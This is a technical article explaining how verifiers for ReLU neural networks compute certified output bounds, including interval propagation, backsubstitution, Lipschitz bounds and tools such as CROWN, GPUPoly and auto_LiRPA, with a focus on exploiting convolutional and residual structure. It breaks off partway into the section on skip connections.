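# Using convolutional and residual structure to compute tighter bounds in neural network verification

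## What a verifier bounds, and what convolutions and skip connections offer it

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a trained network can and cannot output. Researchers most often study local robustness, which for an image classifier means giving the same answer for a picture and every slightly altered copy of it. Testing cannot settle this because there are too many copies. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small colour picture with 3,072 pixel values. If each value can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, there are already 3^3072 possible pictures. A verifier analyses the whole set at once and returns a number that the network's output provably cannot cross.

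The networks considered here are stacks of layers. In the notation of *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a layer maps an input vector x to f(Ax + b), where A is a weight matrix, b is a bias vector and f is an activation function. Here f is nearly always ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each coordinate of a layer's output is a neuron, and its value z before the ReLU is its pre-activation. A classifier's last layer outputs one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

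### Balls, margins and bounds

The perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within distance ε of a given input x₀, measured in some norm. With the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel can change by at most ε independently of the others, so the ball is a box. The ℓ2 ball instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to ε.

The margin of the correct class c over a rival class t is the difference of their scores, f_c(x) − f_t(x). If the margin over every rival stays above zero throughout the ball, the network classifies every input in the ball as c. Bounding this difference directly gives a tighter bound than bounding the two scores separately. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the verifier CROWN, does this by subtracting one row of the last weight matrix from another.

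A certified bound is a bound on a network's output that holds for every input in the allowed set. A method is sound if no allowed input violates its bounds, and a bound is tight if it is close to the true extreme value. Suppose the smallest margin over the allowed set is 0.4. A lower bound of 0.3 is sound and fairly tight. A lower bound of −5 is also sound but useless, because it leaves open whether an attack exists. A lower bound of 0.5 is wrong because the margin can fall to 0.4.

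### Why verifiers settle for bounds

Computing the exact extreme value is NP-complete when phrased as the yes-or-no question of whether some allowed input produces a forbidden output. No known algorithm answers this question in time polynomial in the size of the network. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in the earlier proofs, and their argument shows where the difficulty comes from. Every ReLU is either active, passing its value on, or inactive, returning zero. Once that choice is fixed for every neuron, the network becomes a linear function, and a linear program finds the answer quickly. But k undecided neurons allow up to 2^k combinations.

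The other half of the proof encodes 3SAT in the network. 3SAT asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each. For inputs that are 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) is 0 if all three are 0 and 1 otherwise, so it computes a logical "or". Adding up the clause outputs shows whether all the clauses hold, and a further ReLU construction rules out inputs well away from 0 and 1.

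Deciding whether a bad input exists is hard even for small networks. Sälzer and Lange prove it NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it NP-complete for networks four neurons wide. Proving that no bad input exists is the complementary problem, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it is coNP-hard even for two layers.

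These are worst cases, and many real instances are manageable. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, on the field's yearly contest, that the best tools combine linear bounds on GPUs with branch-and-bound, a search that splits a problem into cases (this neuron active, this neuron inactive) and bounds each one. Even so, on six convolutional networks trained to be easier to verify, the winning tool left 2,994 of 60,000 tasks undecided after 1,000 seconds each. The search computes new bounds for each case, so it matters a great deal how tight a single bound is and how much computation it takes.

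### Linear bounds around one input

A network with three neurons is enough to show the main techniques. The numbers come from a larger example in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the verifier DeepPoly. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], so the input region is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around zero. The hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the output is y = h₁ + h₂. The true maximum of y is 2.

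Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, moving forward layer by layer. Both pre-activations lie in [−2, 2], so both hidden neurons lie in [0, 2] and y lies in [0, 4]. For y to reach 4, x₂ would have to be 1 in h₁ and −1 in h₂ at the same time. The bound is loose because intervals don't capture such dependencies.

A linear relaxation keeps the record. It encloses the ReLU between two straight lines over the known range [l, u] of the pre-activation z. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) sets out the cases:

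- If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the neuron is stable. The ReLU is then exactly z or exactly 0, and nothing is lost.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. The best upper line runs through the points (l, 0) and (u, u), which gives ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line is αz, with any slope α between 0 and 1.

For the range [−2, 2] the upper line is z/2 + 1. Backsubstitution now rewrites the bound on y in terms of earlier and earlier layers until only inputs are left:

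y = h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x₂ terms cancel, and the bound drops from 4 to 3. If the output were h₁ − h₂, its upper bound would use the lower line for h₂. The last step, from x₁ + 2 to 3, has a closed form. Over an ℓp ball of radius ε around x₀, the maximum of a·x + d is a·x₀ + d + ε‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For an ℓ∞ ball, ‖a‖_q is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and for an ℓ2 ball it is the Euclidean length of a.

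The slope α can be chosen freely, and the choice affects how tight the bound is. With α = 0 the lower bound on y is 0, which is exact, but with α = 1 it is 2x₁, which can fall to −2. Singh and colleagues pick whichever of these two slopes leaves less area between the lines, though in this example the areas tie. The later method α-CROWN optimises the slopes. Every slope in the range is sound, so the optimiser can stop at any time and still have a valid bound. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from α-CROWN.

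All this requires l and u for every hidden neuron. These are called the intermediate bounds, and the further apart they are, the looser the lines. In a deeper network, the verifier usually finds them by running backsubstitution from each hidden neuron in turn, as if that neuron were the output. This step accounts for most of the computation. For n layers of N neurons, Müller and colleagues estimate that it takes on the order of n²N³ operations if every matrix is dense.

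A verifier finds a certified radius, a distance within which the network's answer provably cannot change, by trying different values of ε. It computes the margin bound at one ε, then raises ε if the bound is positive and lowers it if not. Zhang and colleagues explain that no formula gives the radius directly because the intermediate bounds also change with ε.

### Lipschitz bounds that hold everywhere

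The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. It doesn't depend on a particular input, so one calculation covers every input. If the margin at x₀ is m and the margin function has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, then the margin at distance r is at least m − Lr, so the certified radius is m/L. If L instead bounds the Lipschitz constant of the full score vector in ℓ2, the difference between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast, so the certified radius is m/(√2·L).

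The simplest way to bound L is to multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, state that the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants, and the constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants. ReLU has constant 1. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector in Euclidean length. In the example, both weight matrices have spectral norm √2, so L ≤ 2. The box [−1, 1]² lies inside a Euclidean ball of radius √2, which gives y ≤ 2√2, or about 2.83.

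To make the example a classification problem, suppose y is the score of the rival class and the correct class has a constant score of 2.5.

| Method | Upper bound on y at ε = 1 | Certified ℓ∞ radius around zero |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 4 | 0.63 |
| Backsubstitution | 3 | 0.83 |
| Product of spectral norms | 2.83 | 0.88 |
| Exact | 2 | 1.25 |

The norm product does well here partly because the layers happen to stretch inputs in matching directions, which makes the product equal the true Lipschitz constant. In a deep network these directions seldom align, and the product can far exceed the constant. Enclosing a box in a Euclidean ball also multiplies the radius, and therefore the bound, by √n in n dimensions, which is about 55 for 3,072 pixel values. A global constant also ignores local behaviour that would allow a tighter bound. Within an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 from (−1,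 0), both hidden neurons are inactive, so linear bounds give y = 0 exactly, while the Lipschitz bound still allows 0.2.

Linear bounds suit cases that need the best guarantee for one particular input, while Lipschitz bounds are better for certifying very many inputs with little computation or for controlling a network's sensitivity during training.

### What a convolution and a residual block look like to a verifier

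A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, the kernel, along its input. With the kernel (1, 2, −1), five inputs and three outputs, the layer is this matrix:

```
1   2  −1   0   0
0   1   2  −1   0
0   0   1   2  −1
```

Six of the fifteen entries are zero, and the other nine repeat three numbers. Layers of realistic size have far more zeros and repetition. For example, a layer with 3×3 kernels that turns a 32×32 image with 3 colour channels into 16 channels of the same size corresponds to a matrix with about 50 million entries. Each row has at most 27 non-zero entries out of 3,072, and the whole matrix contains only 432 separate weights. If a generic verifier stores it as a dense matrix, over 99% of its multiplications are by zero.

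The zeros persist over several layers. The receptive field of a neuron is the part of an earlier layer, or of the image, that can influence it. After two layers with the kernel above, a neuron's receptive field is five inputs wide. A neuron's dependence set, a term used by Müller and colleagues, is the set of neurons in an earlier layer that appear in its bound after some steps of backsubstitution. In a plain convolutional chain, the dependence set grows the same way, first to three neurons and then to five.

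Many convolutional networks also contain batch normalisation, which during training rescales each channel using the mean and variance of the current batch of images. Once training is over it uses fixed averages μ and σ², and only a scaling and a shift remain, as *CNN-Cert* (2018), a framework for certifying convolutional networks, makes explicit. If the layer before it computes z = Wx + b, the result is

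γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + s) + β = (rW)x + r(b − μ) + β, with r = γ/√(σ² + s),

where γ and β are learned numbers and s is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Since r is a single number per output channel, it multiplies that channel's whole kernel, and the folded layer is still a convolution with the same zeros. The folding should come before any norm calculation, because r changes how far the layer stretches its input. Batch normalisation that does not directly follow a linear layer can stay as a diagonal linear layer of its own, which backsubstitution handles exactly.

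A residual block computes y = x + f(x), where f is typically two convolutions with a ReLU between them. The skip connection is the path that carries x unchanged to the addition. In matrix form, a block with one hidden ReLU is y = x + W₂ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Since x feeds two paths that meet at the addition, the network is no longer a plain chain of layers.

Six properties follow that a verifier can use:

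- Locality: a neuron depends on a small neighbourhood, so its linear bound has few coefficients.
- Small fan-in: each neuron has few direct inputs, which leaves room for costlier relaxations that treat those inputs jointly.
- Weight sharing: one kernel describes the whole layer, so a program can store it once.
- Shift invariance: away from the borders, moving the input (by a multiple of the stride) moves the output accordingly. This allows shortcuts in computing norms.
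- A shared input on two paths: errors and changes on one path can cancel against the other.
- An identity path: the skip connection needs no relaxation and has Lipschitz constant 1.

Neurons that share weights don't necessarily share bounds. Two neurons that apply the same kernel at different places in an image have different ranges [l, u], so their relaxation lines differ, and the coefficients in their bounds no longer match after one ReLU.

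### Cheaper bounds, tighter bounds and networks built for bounding

Structure can help in three ways, and published comparisons easily blur them.

Convolutional structure can make the same bound faster to compute. When *CNN-Cert* uses the same linear bounds on each activation as CROWN, it reaches the same certificates 2.5 to 11.4 times faster, because it works with convolutions instead of the equivalent dense matrices. The computation saved can also make a tighter method practical. Chiu and colleagues bound networks under ℓ2 perturbations with a technique derived from semidefinite programs, a class of convex optimisation problems over matrices. A layer turns a ball into a tilted shape, which their method keeps and its predecessor enclosed in an ellipsoid aligned with the axes. Keeping the shape requires a matrix that relates every input of the layer to every other. In a convolution, two inputs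 interact only if some window contains both, so for a k×k kernel the non-zero entries span at most (2k − 1)×(2k − 1) positions, and the program computes only those.

On one CIFAR-10 network, verified accuracy (the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies) rose from 9% to 39.5%, while the time per image rose from 8 to about 25 seconds. Part of the accuracy gain doesn't depend on the convolution, because the new method also optimises its slopes more freely, which would help on a dense network too.

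Structure can also tighten the bound itself. For example, the residual block y = x − ReLU(x), with a single number x in [−1, 1] as input, has a true range of [−1, 0]. A verifier that bounds the two paths separately and then combines the intervals gets [−2, 1]. A verifier that accounts for both paths sharing the same x can use ReLU(x) ≥ x to get y ≤ 0, and ReLU(x) ≤ x/2 + 1/2 to get y ≥ x/2 − 1/2 ≥ −1. This gives the exact range without changing the network or the relaxation lines.

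Finally, a designer can choose or train the network so that an otherwise crude bound becomes tight. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) note in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that interval bounds can be quite weak for general networks, but show that training a network against those bounds makes them tight. The choice of architecture can also make a bound tight. An orthogonal weight matrix preserves the length of every vector, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, and the product of these constants over any number of such layers is still 1.

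In tests by Chiu and colleagues, the success of multiplying the layers' norms depended heavily on the network. This method certified 77.5% of images on a small MNIST convolutional network whose training had kept its Lipschitz constant low. Attacks showed that no verifier could certify more than 84.5% on that network. The same method certified no images on five networks trained without that constraint, even though the two MNIST networks among them were tested with smaller perturbations.

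Such training reduces accuracy on unaltered images, and the reduction grows with the radius. Among the competition networks that Ladner and colleagues describe, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 classifies 83.54% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 57.19% for the same architecture trained for 8/255.

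## Passing linear bounds back through convolutional layers

Backsubstitution can start from every hidden neuron, so a network with 100,000 hidden neurons can need 100,000 backward passes, compared with nine for the margins of a ten-class classifier. Two works greatly reduced the computation these passes need by using the zeros in convolutions. *CNN-Cert* (AAAI 2019) showed that the bounds keep a convolutional form at every step. GPUPoly (Müller et al., 2021) runs the same kind of pass on a GPU. Faster tools have since replaced both, but the basic step is still in use.

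### One step back

Consider a convolution that follows a ReLU. In one dimension it computes

y_i = Σ_t w_t · ReLU(z_{i+t}) + b,

where t runs over the positions of the kernel and, in a real layer, over the input channels too. Every pre-activation z_j has its own range [l_j, u_j] and therefore its own pair of lines:

α_j z_j ≤ ReLU(z_j) ≤ p_j z_j + q_j.

As before, an unstable neuron has p_j = u_j/(u_j − l_j) and q_j = −l_j p_j. For a stable neuron, both lines coincide with the ReLU.

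An upper bound on y_i needs the upper line wherever the weight is positive. A negative weight reverses the inequality, so there it needs the lower line. *CNN-Cert* therefore splits the kernel into w⁺, which keeps the positive entries and has zeros elsewhere, and w⁻, which keeps the negative ones. Inserting the lines gives

y_i ≤ Σ_t A_{i,t} z_{i+t} + B_i, with

A_{i,t} = w⁺_t p_{i+t} + w⁻_t α_{i+t} and B_i = Σ_t w⁺_t q_{i+t} + b.

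The lower bound has the same form with the two lines swapped. Activations such as tanh also have a constant in their lower line, which adds a similar term with w⁻ to B_i.

The previous convolution computes z_j = Σ_s v_s x_{j+s} + c. After substitution, the coefficient of x_{i+e} is the sum of A_{i,t} v_s over all pairs with t + s = e, so the new row of coefficients is A_i convolved with v. If A_i and v have widths k and k′, the new row has width k + k′ − 1. The substitution also adds c Σ_t A_{i,t} to the constant.

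The result is again a short window of coefficients multiplied by the values of a layer, plus a constant. If those values are also outputs of a ReLU, the verifier splits the new coefficients by sign and repeats the step. Once it reaches the input image, it uses the closed formula for the perturbation ball to turn the row of coefficients into a numerical bound.

*CNN-Cert* loosely calls every such expression a convolution. A strict convolution applies the same kernel everywhere, but A changes with i because neurons that share weights have different bounding lines.

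A small example network has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, which lie within 1 of 1, 0, 0 and 3 respectively. The first convolution has kernel (1, 1), so z₁ = x₁ + x₂ lies in [−1, 3], z₂ = x₂ + x₃ lies in [−2, 2] and z₃ = x₃ + x₄ lies in [1, 5]. After a ReLU, a second convolution with kernel (2, −1) gives the outputs y₁ = 2ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) and y₂ = 2ReLU(z₂) − ReLU(z₃).

The upper line is 0.75z₁ + 0.75 for the first neuron and 0.5z₂ + 1 for the second. The third neuron is always active, so its ReLU is exactly z₃. With a lower slope of 0 for the second neuron, the bounds are

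y₁ ≤ 2(0.75z₁ + 0.75) − 0 = 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5 ≤ 6,

y₂ ≤ 2(0.5z₂ + 1) − z₃ = x₂ − x₄ + 2 ≤ 1.

| Output | Kernel in the network | Coefficients on z | Coefficients on x |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (2, −1) | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 1.5, 0) |
| y₂ | (2, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0, −1) |

Both windows are three inputs wide, as expected from the kernel widths, but their coefficients differ. The bound on y₁ uses the second neuron's lower line, while the bound on y₂ uses its upper line. For y₂ the two x₃ terms cancel, and the bound of 1 is exact, whereas interval bound propagation gives 3.

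### The same certificate in less time

The convolutional form only skips multiplications by zero, so it doesn't tighten the bound. *CNN-Cert* reports results for an eight-layer MNIST network with five filters per layer. Fast-Lin, an older verifier for dense ReLU networks, gives each neuron's upper and lower lines the same slope and certifies an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0203 on this network. CROWN and *CNN-Cert* certify the same radius when they use those lines. Both certify 0.0237 when they choose each neuron's lower slope to suit its range, so the 17% gain over Fast-Lin comes entirely from the choice of slope.

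On a tanh version of the same network, *CNN-Cert* certifies 0.0124 and CROWN 0.0051. *CNN-Cert* gets better bounds because it uses more accurate lines around the activation function, here tanh, and not because of its convolutional method. A dense verifier could use the same lines.

Attacks on the ReLU network produced adversarial images at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.164, about seven times the certified radius, so the true limit lies between the two.

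The most informative speed comparison is with a version of Fast-Lin that stores the layers as sparse matrices, because that version also skips the zeros. The table gives results for ℓ∞ perturbations, averaged over ten test images.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Speed-up over sparse Fast-Lin | Speed-up over dense Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, 5 filters | 3,380 | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| MNIST, 3 layers, 5 filters | 6,260 | 9.4 | 15.9 |
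| MNIST, 6 layers, 5 filters | 12,300 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| MNIST, 8 layers, 5 filters | 14,560 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| MNIST, 8 layers, 10 filters | 29,120 | 0.9 | not reported |
| MNIST, 8 layers, 20 filters | 58,240 | 0.6 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, 20 filters | 58,720 | 1.2 | not reported |

The factor of 25 deserves little weight because it comes from a network with a single hidden layer of 26×26×5 neurons, which leaves almost no layers to pass bounds back through. The sparse version of Fast-Lin also took about twice as long as the dense one on that network, so the overhead of sparse storage probably explains part of the gap. At the other end of the table, *CNN-Cert* took 422 seconds per image and was slower than the sparse version.

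Depth helps explain the decline, because the windows widen with every step. The last two networks have almost the same number of hidden neurons, but *CNN-Cert* is ahead on the one with five layers and behind on the one with eight, so size alone doesn't explain the decline.

*CNN-Cert* estimates that its method takes on the order of r²m⁶k⁴n³ operations for a network with m layers, k×k kernels, n filters per layer and an r×r image, compared with r⁶m²n³ for the equivalent dense network. The dense count is larger by a factor of (r/(mk))⁴. For 28×28 images and 3×3 kernels, that factor is about 470 with two layers and less than 2 with eight. These estimates leave out constants, and the measured speed-ups over dense Fast-Lin span a much narrower range, from about 16 down to 3.4, but the speed-ups do fall with depth as the formula predicts.

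### How far back a window reaches

*CNN-Cert* ran on a CPU, where sparse matrices are a reasonable alternative. They are much less suitable for a GPU, which is fast when thousands of threads do the same arithmetic on regular blocks of numbers, because their non-zero entries are scattered. The CPU version of DeepPoly stored each bound as a sparse list of coefficients, each with its neuron index. Simple GPU versions stored full dense matrices instead, and Müller and colleagues report that these ran out of memory on networks with about 170,000 neurons.

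GPUPoly avoids both problems by working out in advance where the non-zero coefficients will be. After some steps of backsubstitution, the dependence set of a neuron in a convolutional chain is always a solid block: W×W positions, with all the channels at each position. The width follows a simple recurrence. It starts at W = 1, and passing back through a layer with filter size f and stride s gives

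W_next = (W − 1)·s + f.

The two outermost neurons in the window are W − 1 positions apart. In the previous layer, their filters start (W − 1)·s positions apart, and the last filter covers f positions from its start.

The block's position is just as easy to find. Without padding, the window of a neuron at position i starts at position S·i, where S is the product of the strides passed so far. Padding only shifts this starting point. Given W and S, a program can store the coefficients in a small dense array without a list of indices.

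With 3×3 filters and stride 1, the width grows from 1 to 3, 5 and then 7, so after three steps back the bound of one neuron covers 7×7 positions. If the layer reached is 32×32 with 64 channels, the row needs 7·7·64 = 3,136 coefficients. A dense row would need 32·32·64 = 65,536, about 21 times as many.

The difference matters because the verifier processes many rows. If the starting layer also has 65,536 neurons and each needs a bound, the dense matrix takes 17 gigabytes at four bytes per coefficient, while the windows take 0.8. The GPU that Müller and colleagues used had 16 gigabytes of memory.

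### Each step as a transposed convolution

A convolution computes each neuron from a window of values in the layer before. Backsubstitution works in reverse, spreading a neuron's coefficient over the window that feeds it. In one dimension, with stride s and kernel weights w_t, a neuron at position a of the current window with coefficient m adds m·w_t to the coefficient at position a·s + t in the layer before, for every t in the kernel. Summing these contributions over all the neurons in the window is a transposed convolution, which deep-learning libraries already use to enlarge images.

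Passing bounds back through the ReLU between two convolutions only multiplies each coefficient by the slope of the appropriate bounding line and adds to the constant. GPUPoly performs a separate transposed convolution for each row, in parallel. It treats the sum over channels as a matrix multiplication, which GPUs do well.

Passing one row back through a layer takes W²·f²·C·C′ multiplications, because each of its W²·C coefficients is multiplied by the weights at f² filter positions for each of the C′ channels in the layer before. In the example, the third step goes from a 5×5 window to a 7×7 window and takes 25·9·64·64 = 921,600 multiplications. Multiplying a dense row by a dense matrix takes 65,536², or about 4.3 billion. The step therefore needs about 4,700 times less arithmetic. This saving is far bigger than the one in memory because the dense method multiplies by the zeros in both the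 row and the matrix. Summed over all the layers, the count grows with m⁴, while the estimate for *CNN-Cert* grows with m⁶.

### When the saving disappears

Three features of a network use up the saving.

With 3×3 filters and stride 1, the window widens by two positions per step. After ten steps it covers 21×21 of the 32×32 positions, or 43%. After sixteen it covers all of them, and the row is as long as a dense one, so no memory is saved. The filter is still sparse, however, so a step through a layer of r×r positions takes r²/f² times fewer multiplications than the dense product, or about 114 times fewer in this example.

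A stride multiplies the width the window has already reached. With stride 2 at every step, the widths are 3, 7, 15 and 31. The layers also get wider on the way back, so the window's share of the layer grows more slowly than its width. But strides leave the late layers of a network with very few positions, each of which depends on a large part of the image. If four convolutions with stride 2 shrink a 32×32 image to 2×2 positions, each position depends on a 31×31 block of pixels.

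**Dense layers.** A neuron in a dense layer depends on every neuron in the previous layer, so its row has full length from the first step. This matters little in most image classifiers because the dense layers come last and are small. A dense layer of 512 neurons has 512 rows of 65,536 coefficients each, or about 34 million numbers. The windows in the example above take up 206 million because there are 128 times as many rows. A dense layer near the input would be much worse, since every later neuron would depend on everything that layer depends on.

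Skip connections also change how a verifier tracks the coefficients, because a residual block has two paths with windows of different sizes. GPUPoly passes the bounds back through each path separately and adds the coefficients where the paths meet.

### Skipping neurons whose sign is settled

The verifier can skip the backward pass for any neuron already known to be stable, because that neuron's relaxation is already exact. In the example with four inputs, it can skip z₃, which interval arithmetic places in [1, 5] and is therefore always positive.

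Müller and colleagues build this into the order of the work:

1. A cheap interval pass gives every hidden neuron a first range.
2. At each ReLU layer, GPUPoly copies only the rows of neurons that could still have either sign into a smaller matrix.
3. It passes these rows back layer by layer. At regular points it inserts the known ranges, which gives a valid bound straight away, and drops any row whose sign is now settled.
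4. The improved ranges go into a new interval pass over the later layers, and the work moves on to the next ReLU layer.

The shortcut does not change the results. In the worst case, every row goes back to the image, and the extra checks add almost no computation by comparison. GPUPoly also uses the smaller matrix to process the rows in pieces when the full set does not fit in memory.

How much this helps depends on how the network was trained. The median time per image was 0.5 milliseconds on an MNIST network of 48,000 neurons trained for certified robustness, and 266 milliseconds on one of 88,000 neurons with ordinary training. Training for robustness leaves few neurons with an undecided sign, and so few rows to pass back, whereas the difference in size is too small to explain a factor of 500. On the few images where early termination fails, the time is orders of magnitude longer than the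 median.

The median time on the ordinary network was 0.27 seconds, compared with 271 seconds for the CPU version of DeepPoly, which produces equally precise bounds. On a CIFAR-10 network trained for robustness, the median fell from 309 seconds to 4.5 milliseconds. These speedups combine the effects of faster hardware, the windows and early termination, and the experiments don't show how much each contributed.

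### How cheaper passes verify more images

The comparison between GPUPoly and CROWN-IBP shows how much a tighter method can gain once convolutional structure makes it affordable.

CROWN-IBP takes all its intermediate bounds from interval propagation and runs backsubstitution only once, from the output. This makes it very fast, but the wide intervals lead to loose linear bounds on every unstable ReLU. GPUPoly runs backsubstitution for the hidden neurons too. Müller and colleagues tested both on eight purely convolutional networks, using ℓ∞ perturbations and all 10,000 test images of each dataset. In the table, "certified" means that training minimised a guaranteed bound, with the method in brackets.

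| Network | Training | Correctly classified | Verified by CROWN-IBP | Verified by GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSuper | ordinary | 9,901 | 0 | 8,885 |
| MNIST ConvBig | certified (DiffAI) | 9,703 | 5,312 | 8,809 |
| MNIST IBP_large_0.2 | certified (CROWN-IBP) | 9,895 | 4,071 | 7,122 |
| MNIST IBP_large_0.4 | certified (CROWN-IBP) | 9,820 | 9,332 | 9,338 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | certified (DiffAI) | 4,599 | 1,654 | 2,650 |
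| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | certified (DiffAI) | 4,615 | 1,672 | 2,838 |
| CIFAR-10 IBP_large_2_255 | certified (CROWN-IBP) | 7,082 | 5,450 | 5,588 |
| CIFAR-10 IBP_large_8_255 | certified (CROWN-IBP) | 4,540 | 3,289 | 3,298 |

On the ordinary network, CROWN-IBP verifies none of the correctly classified images, while GPUPoly verifies 90% of them. The perturbation there is only 8/255, compared with about 0.3 on the other MNIST networks. Interval bounds are therefore useless on this network even for small changes, and GPUPoly's result does not show that the network withstands large ones.

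At the other extreme, GPUPoly verifies only six more images than CROWN-IBP out of 9,820 on IBP_large_0.4. This network was trained against CROWN-IBP's bounds, which made them nearly as tight as GPUPoly's. Full backsubstitution therefore adds little on such a network and takes longer, at 2.9 milliseconds per image against 0.19 for CROWN-IBP. On ConvSuper it took 266 milliseconds against 0.3, but CROWN-IBP was of no use on that network.

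A dense implementation of CROWN with unlimited memory would have verified about the same images as GPUPoly, so the comparison doesn't show that convolutional structure makes a bound tight. Müller and colleagues left CROWN out of the comparison because the GPU version available to them ran out of memory on most of the networks.

### Patches in auto_LiRPA

That gap soon closed. The implementation in question was part of auto_LiRPA, an open-source library that computes linear bounds for PyTorch networks. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), the paper behind the library, extended backsubstitution from simple chains to arbitrary computation graphs. It lists the earlier tools Fast-Lin and CROWN as CPU programs for fully connected networks. The library added a memory-efficient GPU version of the backward bounds for convolutional layers on 31 October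 2020, according to its change log. The out-of-memory results for CROWN probably concern code from before that date.

The library's compact format, called "patches", stores only the block of coefficients inside each neuron's window and leaves out the zeros around it. GPUPoly's dependence sets use the same idea, with small dense blocks whose position in the layer follows from the strides and padding. The library's alternative "matrix" mode writes out the full row for each neuron.

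Users can choose between patches and matrix modes in α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on auto_LiRPA that won the yearly verification competition in 2021. MathWorks, whose software offers α,β-CROWN as one of its algorithms, lists patches mode as the default. It describes patches mode as efficient but not available for every architecture, and matrix mode as slow but more widely supported. Both modes give the same bound in exact arithmetic, so a user whose network fails in patches mode can switch to matrix mode without losing tightness, if they have enough time and memory.

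Other settings that save memory do affect the bound. When α-CROWN optimises its lower slopes, each hidden neuron where a backward pass starts can have its own slopes for all the ReLUs before it, which means a very large number of variables for a layer with tens of thousands of neurons. The page *Bound Options* in auto_LiRPA's documentation describes a setting that makes all the neurons of a layer share one set of slopes, which slightly loosens the bound. By default, the library also optimises only the last layer's bounds, not the intermediate ones. These settings are worth checking before comparing published results for "α-CROWN".

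### What verifiers do now

Larger methods now use backsubstitution through windows as a component. The current documentation of auto_LiRPA lists versions that optimise the slopes, add the constraints that arise when branch-and-bound splits a neuron into its two cases, or add cutting planes, which are further linear inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of values. *SDP-CROWN* (2025), a method for ℓ2 perturbations, keeps the backward pass and adds a limit on the Euclidean length of a layer's pre-activations. These additions tighten the bounds and make it more important that a single pass takes little compute, because a search may run thousands of passes.

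Recent work on this backward pass has moved from hand-written GPU code to compilers. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) presents Neuton, a compiler that takes a description of what a verifier does to one neuron and generates code for whole layers. The description of DeepPoly is about 20 lines long. To avoid dense matrices, Neuton stores coefficients in several kinds of block, three of which match the stages of the derivation above. One kind holds a shared kernel for a convolution on its own, another holds a diagonal for the slopes of a ReLU layer, and the third holds separate windows of coefficients for every step after the two are combined.

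Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* that, in this arrangement, the CPU has to keep working out which blocks overlap and how wide the next windows will be while the GPU multiplies coefficients. The GPU is often idle until the CPU finishes, and the whole procedure is repeated for each image. But the recurrence for W contains no weights and no ε, so the widths depend only on the architecture and can be computed once, before any image is processed. Their system, Scepter, does this and generates a fixed program for each architecture. They prove that this program computes the same bounds as the general version in exact arithmetic.

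When running DeepPoly on GPUs, Scepter was on average 5.7 times faster than auto_LiRPA and 6.6 times faster than GPUPoly on the networks that both systems in each comparison could handle. It also finished analyzing VGG-16, a convolutional network with 13.6 million neurons. The largest network that any other DeepPoly implementation completed had about 968,000 neurons.

Even when the analysis finishes, the bounds are still DeepPoly's and may be too loose to certify a single image at that size. A test with input splitting, which divides the input region into smaller parts and bounds each one, gives better evidence of practical value. The architecture is the same for every part, so the generated program can be reused. With a limit of 25 seconds per instance, Scepter proved 68 properties for which the same splitting procedure timed out when it used auto_LiRPA.

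## Passing linear bounds through skip connections

Backsubstitution follows a single path to the input in a plain chain of layers, but a residual block y = x + f(x) has two paths back to the same x. A verifier that bounds the two paths separately and adds the results is still sound, but its bounds can be much looser than necessary. To avoid this, the verifier mainly needs to add the two paths' coefficients at x before computing bounds.

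### One input on two paths

For the block y = x − ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], interval addition gives [−2, 1], while the true range is [−1, 0]. The lower bound of −2 would require x to be −1 on the skip path and 1 inside the ReLU, and the upper bound of 1 would require x to be 1 on the skip path and at most 0 inside the ReLU.

The intervals are loose because, as x increases, one path raises y and the other lowers it. In y = x + ReLU(x), both paths increase with x, so interval addition gives the exact range [−1, 2]. Trained blocks have weights of both signs, so their paths often have opposing effects.

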